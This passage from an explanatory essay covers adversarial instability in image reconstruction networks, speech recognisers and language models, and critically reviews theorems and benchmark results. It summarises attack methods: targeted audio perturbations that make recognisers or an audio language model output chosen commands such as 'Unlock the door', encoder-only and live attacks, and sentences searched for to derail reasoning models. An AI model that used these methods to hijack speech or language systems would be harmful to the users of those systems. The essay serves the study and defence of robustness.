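| y = 0.005 | any, including 0 | impossible | compromise is enough | compromise is enough |
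| y = 0.05 | any except 0 | needs the sign of t | needs the sign of t | compromise is enough |

In a class that contains both rows, three digits are impossible, two digits require unlimited data, and one digit requires a single rough reading.

The example also shows that the solution need not depend continuously on A even when AAᵀ is well-conditioned. Here AAᵀ is a single number, so its condition number is 1, yet the solution jumps when t changes sign.

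### The barrier in an experiment

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated Theorem 2 with a 19 × 20 matrix made from a cosine transform. They tested two kinds of network on the last minimisation problem, with λ = 1. One was LISTA, whose layers imitate the steps of a classical sparse solver and which was trained on 8,000 samples. The other was their own design, FIRENET. The table gives the distance from each network's output to the nearest true minimiser, for inputs accurate to 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰.

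| Target error 10⁻ᴷ | LISTA | FIRENET |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2999690 / 0.3000000 / 0.3000000 | 0.2597827 / 0.2598050 / 0.2598052 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030000 for all three | 0.0025980 for all three |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000030 for all three | 0.0000015 for all three |

The inputs become about a million times more accurate from the coarsest to the finest, but the errors don't shrink. Both networks fail to get K digits right, though they do get K − 1. The theorem proves the impossibility, and the table only illustrates it, since two failures can't prove that every algorithm fails. The size of the barrier also depends on the chosen class, and this matters in practice because an error of 0.3 could ruin an image, while nobody would notice an error of 0.000003.

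### When an algorithm can succeed

Colbrook and colleagues also give a condition on A under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. It concerns images that are "sparse in levels". Wavelets describe an image at several scales, from coarse to fine, and such an image has at most s₁ non-zero coefficients at one scale, s₂ at the next, and so on up to the last of r scales. Let Δ be any set of positions that respects these limits. The matrix has the robust null space property in levels if there are constants ρ, between 0 and 1, and γ > 0 such that every vector x satisfies

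‖x_Δ‖ ≤ ρ‖x_rest‖₁ / √(r(s₁ + … + s_r)) + γ‖Ax‖.

Here x_Δ contains the entries of x in Δ, and x_rest contains the others. If x lies in the kernel of A, the last term is zero, and the inequality prevents x from having most of its weight in a few positions. Two very different sparse images therefore can't produce nearly the same scanner measurements. This removes the conflict between accuracy and stability that the kernel otherwise causes, at least for sparse images.

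The matrix (1, 1 + t) fails this test even when Δ holds a single position. Its kernel consists of multiples of (1 + t, −1), and one entry is always at least as large as the other in absolute value, so ρ would have to be at least 1. A scanner that records the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ between three pixels passes the test for any single position with ρ = 1/2, because its kernel contains only images with three equal pixels, and each pixel is then half the sum of the other two. Two different images with one bright pixel each therefore always give this scanner different measurements.

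Theorem 3 turns the property into a network. The algorithm receives A, the sparsity limits and the two constants, but no training images. It returns a Fast Iterative Restarted Network, or FIRENET, with a number of layers proportional to n. Let δ limit the sum of two quantities, the noise and the distance between the true coefficients x and the nearest vector that is sparse in levels. Then, up to constant factors, the network's error is at most

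δ + e⁻ⁿ.

The layers are the steps of a classical optimisation method for the last minimisation problem, and the method periodically restarts from its latest estimate with adjusted settings. The restarts make the second term shrink exponentially. *On the existence of stable and accurate neural networks for image reconstruction*, by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, gave an earlier construction in which the corresponding term fell only as 1/n. Reducing the term a thousandfold required a thousand times as many layers in the older network, but requires raising n by only about 7 in a FIRENET.

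Theorem 4 shows that the condition can be met in an idealised form of MRI. If one draws the sampling pattern at random in a prescribed way, the matrix meets the condition with high probability for images that are sparse in Haar wavelets, the simplest kind. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients. In a test with 15% sampling and 2% Gaussian noise, the reconstruction error fell exponentially with depth until it reached the error of the exact minimiser.

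FIRENETs need the constants ρ and γ, or a search over possible values. In his talk, Colbrook lists two extensions. One, from 2022, replaces the null space property with a broader condition that also covers TV minimisation and the completion of partly known matrices. The other, from a 2025 paper by Adcock, Colbrook and Neyra-Nesterenko, is a restart scheme that does not need such parameters.

### FIRENETs under attack

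Colbrook and colleagues attacked a FIRENET with the gradient search that had made AUTOMAP fail, using the same brain image and 60% sampling. They computed the perturbations for the FIRENET itself, and these were at least as large in the Euclidean norm as those that ruined AUTOMAP's image. Although they tuned the search far more than they had needed to for AUTOMAP, the error stayed at or below the order of the perturbation.

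Here a theorem limits the damage from every perturbation, whereas a failed attack is usually only weak evidence of stability. The limit contains constants and applies only if the sampling pattern has the null space property, which random patterns can be designed to have. With the standard fastMRI pattern, both TV minimisation and a network had shown artefacts under attack.

AUTOMAP is also a weak baseline. A FIRENET is sparse regularisation in the form of a network, and when Genzel and colleagues attacked classical and learned methods equally, TV minimisation, which is also a form of sparse regularisation, was no more stable than networks trained with noise. The comparison with AUTOMAP therefore does not show whether a FIRENET would be more stable than a well-trained network.

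In another experiment, the researchers gave a 25-layer FIRENET the perturbed measurements, with AUTOMAP's ruined image as its starting image. The FIRENET removed the damage, and the combined network also withstood attacks, probably because a FIRENET repeatedly corrects the image to fit the measurements, which the attack had hardly changed.

### Classifiers of a fixed size

For classifiers, Bastounis and colleagues proved a different kind of barrier in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. They fix the number of layers and neurons before the data arrive, and the networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For certain classification rules and data distributions, and with enough examples, three things then hold with high probability:

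- Some network of the fixed size labels every training and validation example correctly.
- For every network of that size, a single tiny perturbation of at most two input values causes errors on many of the examples.
- A larger network is correct on all the examples and in a small region around each of them.

In the proof, the label depends only on the input value x₁. The label is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 otherwise, so it alternates faster and faster as x₁ approaches zero. The other input value, x₂, is a faint signal that reveals the label in the data.

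| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | δ | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | δ | 1 |

The function x₂/δ labels every example correctly, and a tiny network can compute it. But subtracting δ from x₂ lowers the function's output by 1 without changing the true label, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

Once the hint is gone, a network can use only x₁, and a small network can't reproduce all the alternations in the labels. With one hidden layer of ten neurons, its output along a line has at most 11 straight pieces, so it crosses the decision threshold at most 11 times. It therefore misclassifies at least 494 of 1,000 examples with alternating labels. A network of that size that was accurate before the attack must have relied on the hint.

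The larger network's output depends only on x₁, with a separate narrow bump for each example with label 1. Each bump takes four neurons, so the network has to grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training can remove the instability if the architecture is fixed.

They also prove, in a result like Theorem 2, that some training sets have a network of the fixed size that fits them, but no randomised algorithm can compute the network's outputs on those examples with probability above 1/2. The same points make this plausible. A small network can use the hint to fit the labels perfectly when δ is positive, however small, but no small network fits them when δ is zero, because there is no hint. An algorithm that receives only approximations can't distinguish the two cases.

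### Do the theorems explain failures in practice?

The hint is realistic in that it is an extreme version of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Bastounis and colleagues cite that experiment as empirical evidence for their mechanism. The rest of the construction is much further from practice.

One problem with the theorem is the amount of data it requires. The number of examples must exceed a constant C times P^(3/2), where P is the product of the layer widths after adding 1 to each. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P is 101², or 10,201, and P^(3/2) is about a million. The conditions in the proof make C about 4 million, so the theorem applies only beyond about 4 trillion examples, while MNIST has 60,000 training digits. A sharper proof might need fewer, but large modern networks have so many layers and neurons that no data set could be nearly big enough.

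The larger network is also stable only in a narrow sense. It withstands the loss of the hint, but for a million examples the proof guarantees the correct label only for changes in x₁ below 10⁻⁵⁰, whereas one brightness step in an ordinary photograph is about 0.004. The guaranteed range is this small largely because the rule's true labels alternate at tiny distances. On MNIST, adversarial training improved both stability and accuracy in networks of a fixed design. This result counts against applying the theorem's conclusion to classifiers in general, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers other data.

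Theorem 2 limits accuracy, but an inaccurate network can still be stable, like the compromise (y/2, y/2) in the example with two unknowns. The theorem also requires one algorithm to handle an infinite class of matrices, chosen to contain near-ties. If a hospital uses one fixed matrix and a finite list of measurements, some program prints the right network, even if nobody can tell which program it is.

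The AUTOMAP comparison is the clearest evidence that instability can have another cause. An algorithm computed a stable network with good accuracy, FIRENET, for the same image and sampling matrix, so non-computability can't be why AUTOMAP is unstable. A simpler explanation is that AUTOMAP's training rewarded accuracy on typical scans and did not penalise sensitivity to rare directions. Colbrook and colleagues write that their results help "shed light" on why training produces unstable networks. The results prove that a good network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it, but they don't show that this causes the instabilities in MRI.

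### Computing with exact real numbers

Some of these barriers depend on what a computer can read and store. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, compare two idealised machines. A Turing machine, the standard model of digital computers, works with finite strings of symbols. A Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which they use as a model of analog hardware, stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies or compares them in a single step.

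They build on two earlier papers, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) and *Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022). They conclude that exact machines could provide trustworthy solvers for inverse problems under fairly general conditions, while Turing machines can't guarantee this to the same degree. In the example with two unknowns, an exact machine succeeds because it holds the true value of t, so it can check in one step whether t is positive, negative or zero and then choose the right network.

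This is compatible with Theorem 2, which Colbrook and colleagues also prove for Blum–Shub–Smale machines, because in that theorem even the exact machine receives only approximations of A and y. Exact arithmetic can't recover the missing information. Bastounis and colleagues assume inexact inputs for the same reason, and cite the mathematician Stephen Smale, who argued that algorithms that work only in exact arithmetic offer limited understanding.

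The assumption of approximate input is closer to practice, because real scanners and analog devices are both noisy. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that analog computing has no generally accepted mathematical model, and that it is uncertain whether its theoretical advantage can be achieved in practice. They add that inverse problems are unusual in deep learning because the matrix A is known, so their conclusions may not carry over to other tasks. Exact computation would not remove the sensitivity, because the correct solution in the example jumps when t passes through zero.

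## Speech recognition

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen list voice recognition among the unstable applications but cite no study of it. Such studies exist, and some test the same recogniser with both adversarial attacks and random noise.

### From waveform to text

A microphone records air pressure as a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, so ten seconds of speech has about as many input values as the colour photograph in the earlier examples. Most recognisers cut this waveform into short frames and compute the energy in each frequency band of each frame.

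DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser from the 2010s, divides audio into 50 frames per second. For each frame, its network assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a "blank" (written "-" here). The program converts a sequence of these characters to text by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks, so "hhe-ll-lo" becomes "hello". Several sequences can produce the same text, so a text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences. For example, if two frames each give "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, the text "a" can come from "aa", "a-" or "-a", and its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. This scheme is called connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

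Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. An encoder network processes the frequency bands of a 30-second segment, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, taking into account what it has already written. The researchers trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, recorded in many different settings. They added no artificial noise to the original models' training data and relied on the variety of the recordings to make Whisper robust.

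The word error rate is the usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes. It is the number of words one must replace, delete or insert to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

### Why the size is in decibels

The same perturbation may be inaudible under loud speech and obvious under a whisper, so researchers measure its size relative to the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of speech x and a perturbation r is

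20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖r‖) decibels,

with Euclidean norms. Every 20 decibels correspond to a factor of ten. At 0 decibels the perturbation is as strong as the speech, at 20 its norm is a tenth of the speech's, and at 40 it is a hundredth. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet in 2013 would come to about 38 decibels on a photograph with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, prefer this measure to a limit on the perturbation's largest entry because the ear responds to energy rather than to single samples. The measure is still a rough guide to what people hear. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, cite research in which the SNR agreed poorly with listeners' judgements.

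### The first attacks with a chosen phrase

Before 2018, the best attack of this kind could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made DeepSpeech output any phrase t they chose. They minimised

‖r‖² + c · loss(x + r, t)

while keeping the peak of the perturbation below a limit. This is much the same trade-off that Szegedy and colleagues used for images, with c now weighting the loss. Each time the search found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the limit and continued until it found no more. The gradients ran back through the network and the frequency analysis to the individual samples of the waveform.

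Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong phrases for each. The attack produced every phrase without a single misspelling. On average, the perturbation's highest peak was 31 decibels below the speech's, or about a thirty-fifth as high, which they liken to the background noise of a quiet room beside a person talking. The loudest perturbations peaked only about 15 decibels below the speech, at more than a sixth of its height. Making the system transcribe nothing was easier than replacing the words, and took perturbations that peaked more than 45 decibels below the speech.

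A single gradient step could make the system misspell words, but could not make it transcribe a phrase chosen by the attacker. The loss soon stopped falling along the direction of the gradient's sign, so the near-linearity of networks does not explain these attacks well.

These attacks were also fragile. They stopped working when a loudspeaker played the altered recording and a microphone picked it up. Adding random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech also kept the chosen phrase from appearing in the transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation that withstood such noise, but it had to be about 10 decibels louder.

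Later attacks worked even when played through a loudspeaker. Ziv and colleagues credit a 2019 study with perturbations that still worked in realistic rooms. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tested attacks by playing each one ten times on a portable speaker and recording it with a laptop. A stronger penalty on audible perturbations unexpectedly made the attacks more effective, but computing them took far more steps.

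### Whisper in noise and under attack

Whisper is a good test of whether large and varied training data make a recogniser stable. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked it with 200 steps of PGD on 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They also tested it on the same recordings with added white noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies. For comparison, they tested a SpeechBrain network of similar design trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates.

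| Recogniser | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

White noise at 0 decibels has a hundred times the norm of the attack at 40 decibels, yet it did slightly less damage to each of these Whisper models. For a LibriSpeech recording of average length (about 7.4 seconds), the √d law for flat boundaries gives a factor of roughly 345. The measured factor is smaller, but the two are hard to compare directly because noise as strong as the speech also hides sounds that any listener would need to understand the words.

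SpeechBrain and Whisper small are fairly close in size, with 165 and 244 million parameters, so comparing their rows roughly separates the effect of training data from that of size. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the two were almost equal under attack. Whisper's varied training data therefore helped against noise but not, in this comparison, against attacks. Larger Whisper models did better in both tests, although the largest still got about a third of the words wrong under an almost inaudible attack.

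*Whisper-AT* (2023) offers a partial explanation of Whisper's resistance to noise. Whisper's internal representation retains detailed information about background sounds rather than filtering it out, and the network seems to use this information when transcribing speech. That would help with traffic or music, which are common in recordings from the internet, but probably not with a perturbation computed from the network's own gradients.

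Whisper's decoder also has weaknesses that a CTC recogniser lacks. Before transcribing, the multilingual models predict the language of the audio. Olivier and Raj attacked only this prediction, at 45 decibels, and the word error rate of Whisper medium rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. The decoder also predicts where the transcript ends, so an attacker can make it stop early. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that suppress part of the transcript, and finds that on smaller models an attacker can make them less audible while keeping most of their effect.

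### More recognisers on the same recordings

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of models, including Nvidia's Canary and two networks that first learned from unlabelled speech, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The table shows the results on LibriSpeech. The attack columns give the percentage points added to the word error rate, averaged over SNRs from 10 to 40 decibels. The noise scores are also based on added errors, weighted by how badly each noise degrades the sound, so they can be compared between models but not with the attack columns.

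| Recogniser | Clean speech | White noise score | Everyday noise score | Attack made for each recording | One attack for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.7% | 2.7 | 3.0 | +61.7 | +7.7 |
| Whisper large | 3.9% | 3.5 | 2.0 | +43.6 | +3.4 |
| HuBERT XL | 2.1% | 16.3 | 11.1 | +54.4 | +26.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 28.2 | 14.4 | +44.3 | +29.0 |

The white noise scores differ by a factor of ten, but an attack made for each recording severely harmed every model. Canary, which had the best score in white noise, was harmed most. No other recogniser attacked on these recordings did better than Whisper large. The averages include attacks at 10 decibels, which anyone would hear. The ranking also depends on the recordings. On TED talks, the attack added 63.6 points for Whisper large but 17.9 for wav2vec 2.0 large.

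The last column follows the noise scores more closely. A single perturbation for all recordings hardly affected Whisper, which might suggest that Whisper treats it like any other background sound. However, Ziv and colleagues found much stronger universal perturbations for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives audio through a Whisper encoder. They trained one perturbation for each of three phrases, for 30,000 steps, and changed no sample by more than 0.02, where the loudest possible sample is 1. That is roughly 26 decibels by the conversions Olivier and Raj give for LibriSpeech.

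The perturbations made the model output "Unlock the door" in 92.6% of cases when added to unfamiliar recordings, "I will delete your data" in 91.5% and the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" in 72.8%. The low figure for Whisper in the table may therefore reflect a weak search for perturbations. The attack needed gradients only from the encoder, which matters because companies can combine a public encoder with a secret language model.

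Ziv and colleagues also tried random noise with the same limit on each sample. It never produced any of the phrases, so chance does not explain the attack's success. But random noise would almost never produce an exact phrase even if it caused many other errors, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model recognizes speech in noise.

### Noise and attacks at the same loudness

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing wav2vec 2.0 with every perturbation at 20 decibels and confined to three seconds of each recording. White noise left the word error rate within 0.2 percentage points of its normal 2%. PGD raised it to between 12% and 17%, depending on which three seconds it perturbed.

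Their own attack works on live speech. It records one to four seconds of speech, transcribes it and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words. A separate network then uses the audio and text to generate a perturbation for the next three seconds. With no delay between recording and attacking, this raised the word error rate to as much as 35.6%. The computation takes about 0.6 seconds, so the results with delays of 0.5 and 1 second are more realistic. With those delays, the rate was between 11% and 21%.

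This attack beat PGD, which is surprising because PGD had access to the whole recording and the correct transcript. PGD could in principle have found the same perturbation, so its search must have stopped well short of the worst case. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations at 20 decibels is therefore larger than the gap measured with PGD.

The live attack hardly affected Whisper small, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. But Xie and colleagues had trained the attack on wav2vec 2.0, so the result shows only that the perturbations don't transfer between such different designs.

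In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings with PGD, which raised the word error rate of Whisper small from 4.75% to 61%. The same recordings caused error rates of only 8% to 10% on four adversarially trained versions of the model. However, the researchers computed the perturbations on the undefended model, and an attack that transfers better raised the defended models' error rates to between 30% and 39%. An attack computed on the defended models themselves might raise them further.

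With their own method, the defended models got about 70% of words wrong. The method alters an internal description of the speech by up to 10% and then synthesises new audio from it. The 10% limit applies to the description, so the waveform may change a great deal. The defences have a serious gap, but this result isn't clear evidence that the models are unstable under small perturbations.

### Speech and the claim of universality

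The preprint was right to include speech, as there is strong evidence for the first part of its claim, that instability is present. Researchers have found damaging perturbations for old and new recognisers, including CTC networks and Whisper's encoder and decoder.

Whether the network is at fault depends on whether the correct transcript has changed. Because transcription is a decision problem, there must be sounds between "bat" and "pat" where a tiny change alters the right answer. Such borderline sounds cannot explain why a recogniser loses a third of the words in a clearly read sentence at 40 decibels.

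*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) layered a masking sound over speech and compared how well people and machines transcribed it. With the mask at its faintest setting, the listeners' word error rate rose only from 7% to 10%, while DeepSpeech's rose from 13% to 35%, so the recording still contained information that DeepSpeech failed to use. The error rate of CMU Sphinx, an older system, also rose, from 35% to 68%, so the weakness is not confined to deep networks.

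No one has yet shown a recogniser that is both as accurate as Whisper and provably stable. Part of the instability can be avoided, but with a considerable loss of accuracy. When Olivier and Raj applied randomized smoothing to Whisper base, the error rate under attack at 40 decibels fell from 80.4% to 21.4%, but the error rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

The third part, that random inputs can trigger instability, has little support in speech recognition. Noise as strong as the speech causes many errors, but noise that strong is not a small perturbation. At lower noise levels, errors increase gradually. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) trained Whisper tiny on clean Javanese speech, where the word error rate was already 60.4% without noise. It rose to 63.2% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, 72.2% at 10 and 101.5% at 0.

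These averages could hide rare failures. In the test by Xie and colleagues, white noise could have ruined 40% of the words in one out of 200 recordings of equal length while moving the average by only 0.2 points. To find such cases, a tester would have to add many random samples of faint noise to each recording and report the largest change in its transcript as well as the mean.

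## Language models: wording, formatting and rounding

Large language models generate text one token at a time, as Whisper's decoder does, but they start from text instead of sound. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

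### What counts as a small change to text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a change to it can't be made arbitrarily small, as a change to a pixel's brightness can. The number of edited words is a poor measure of the size of a change, because inserting "not" into an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may replace every word without changing the meaning.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a norm can measure the size of a change to that list. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and explains its sensitivity with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and higher-order terms. But most lists of numbers close to a token's list don't correspond to any token, so a small change to the numbers may not match anything a person could type.

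Researchers therefore replace the norm with a rule about what may change. Some experiments allow edits that keep the meaning, such as typos, paraphrases or added sentences, and some allow only changes of layout. Others keep the text the same and make tiny changes to the arithmetic inside the model. The rules for text don't limit the numerical size of the change, so a large effect doesn't prove that the model has a large Lipschitz constant. But they keep the correct answer the same, so if an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model has made an error.

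### Equivalent formats, different accuracy

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on layout alone. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats built from fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". The grammar can change the separator after a field's name, the spacing between fields, capitalization and the numbering of options. The field names, the structure, the instruction and the worked examples stayed the same.

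The test covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with up to 1,000 questions each. The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers drew ten equivalent formats at random. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, which they call the spread, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and exceeded 70 points in several tasks.

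The spread overstates the difference a user should expect between two formats, because it compares the best and worst of ten. If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, a spread of 7.5 points among ten formats would mean a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two random formats would differ by about 2.7 points on average. However, at least 7.5% of the questions switch between right and wrong from the best format to the worst, and the true share may be higher because gains and losses cancel in the total.

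Sclar and colleagues also searched 320 formats for the best and worst. Their algorithm tries formats on small batches of questions and tests those that look best on more batches, then does the same for the worst. For LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, the median spread was 17.1 points, and a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2. For GPT-3.5 the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56.2. These results are hard to compare because GPT-3.5's output had to begin with the exact answer, whereas for LLaMA-2 the correct answer only had to be the most probable of the valid options.

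Changing a single feature of the format can be enough. The table shows some of the striking cases that the researchers selected.

| Only difference between two formats | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer", or no colons | 4.3% or 82.6% |
| No space after "Passage::" and "Answer::", or one space | 7.6% or 63.8% |
| No space after "input::" and "output::", or one space | 61.6% or 41.8% |
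| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in capitals, or in lower case | 61.4% or 71.4% |

The extra space helped in one task and hurt in another, so neither format is better in general. Most single changes had much smaller effects. About 11% moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the model only had to rank the right option highest, and 24% did so when its output had to begin with the exact answer. This suggests that part of the sensitivity comes from answers in an unexpected form rather than from wrong choices.

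The effect of one formatting change also doesn't help to predict the effect of the next. Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily over the three formats. It did so in 32.4% of cases for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, about as often as three numbers in random order would. Gradient attacks on images depend on small changes having predictable effects, whereas a search over formats has to try them one by one. Sclar and colleagues regard the search for prompts that make models break their safety rules as a related problem of finding the prompt with the worst performance.

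### Whether larger and newer models are less sensitive

In their 2023 tests, Sclar and colleagues found that sensitivity persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were more robust. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues extended the comparison to two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

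The study applied four groups of edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. For the fourth group, GPT-4o rewrote the question. An edit counted as meaning-preserving if it kept the correct answer the same and removed no necessary information. This held for 99.8% of the cases that people or a model checked. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst edit in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

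| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
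| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem. The table supports this for typos and other word-level edits, where every model lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points, but not for padding, where the small Llama model lost 21.6 points and the two commercial models lost less than 2. Size seems to help more with meaningless characters around a question than with damaged words inside it, although the smallest Qwen model did better than the middle one.

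The comparison is limited because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The researchers also ran each test only once, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three kinds of word-level edit fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both commercial models came out in 2025, so the figures may not hold for the stronger models of 2026.

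Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most open models' results and for over a quarter in the commercial models'. These shares can be large even when most of a model's answers are stable. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in every version of the prompt, and the other 10% correctly in half the versions. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is 53% of the total.

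Choosing the worst wording can do more damage than these edits, which were not tuned against any particular question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites a gap of 45.5 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that make such models fail on mathematics problems. They targeted DeepSeek R1 but ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, much as black-box attackers of image classifiers use a substitute network. GPT-4o added a sentence to a problem, V3 tried to solve it, and a third model judged the answer. If the answer was still correct, GPT-4o revised the sentence, up to 20 times.

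The search started from 1,618 problems that V3 had solved and found a damaging version of 574. Of these, 114 also misled R1. The researchers checked the successful versions by hand and found that only 60% had kept the original meaning, and R1's answer was truly wrong for about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 problems, or 3.4% of the 1,618.

Rajeev and colleagues then took three sentences from the successful attacks and added each one to 225 new problems. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of the rate on the unaltered problems. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

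| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The headline result that errors triple comes from the last row. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts an error in any of three attempts. If errors on the unaltered problems were independent from run to run, three attempts at an unaltered problem would produce at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%, close to the measured 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would lower these chance figures, but the tripling is still weak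 evidence that the added sentences cause errors.

The single sentences allow a fairer comparison. For R1, doubling the error rate from 1.5% to 3% means about three more errors in 225 problems. According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but the table shows no effect on R1 and an increase of about a quarter for the smaller model.

The two sentences that affected R1 are also not clearly irrelevant. The question about 175 is a false hint, and the advice about saving can look like part of the problem. In one example, a shop costs $25,000 to open, has expenses of $1,500 a month and pays back its cost in ten months, so its revenue must be $4,000 a month. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625, which would be correct if the owner set aside 20% of her monthly profit of $3,125 and used the remaining $2,500 to pay back the cost. The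 model probably treated the advice as a condition, as some pupils might.

With the added sentences, 28% of R1's responses also grew to more than one and a half times their original length, as did 26.4% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 16.8% of those from o3-mini. Length varies between runs of the same prompt too, so part of this increase may be chance. Rajeev and colleagues compared their sentences with reruns of the unaltered problems, not with randomly chosen irrelevant sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from their search and how much any extra sentence would have caused.

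### How a rounding error changes a text

Rounding can also make a language model give different answers to exactly the same prompt, even under greedy decoding. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart.

With so few digits, the order of additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

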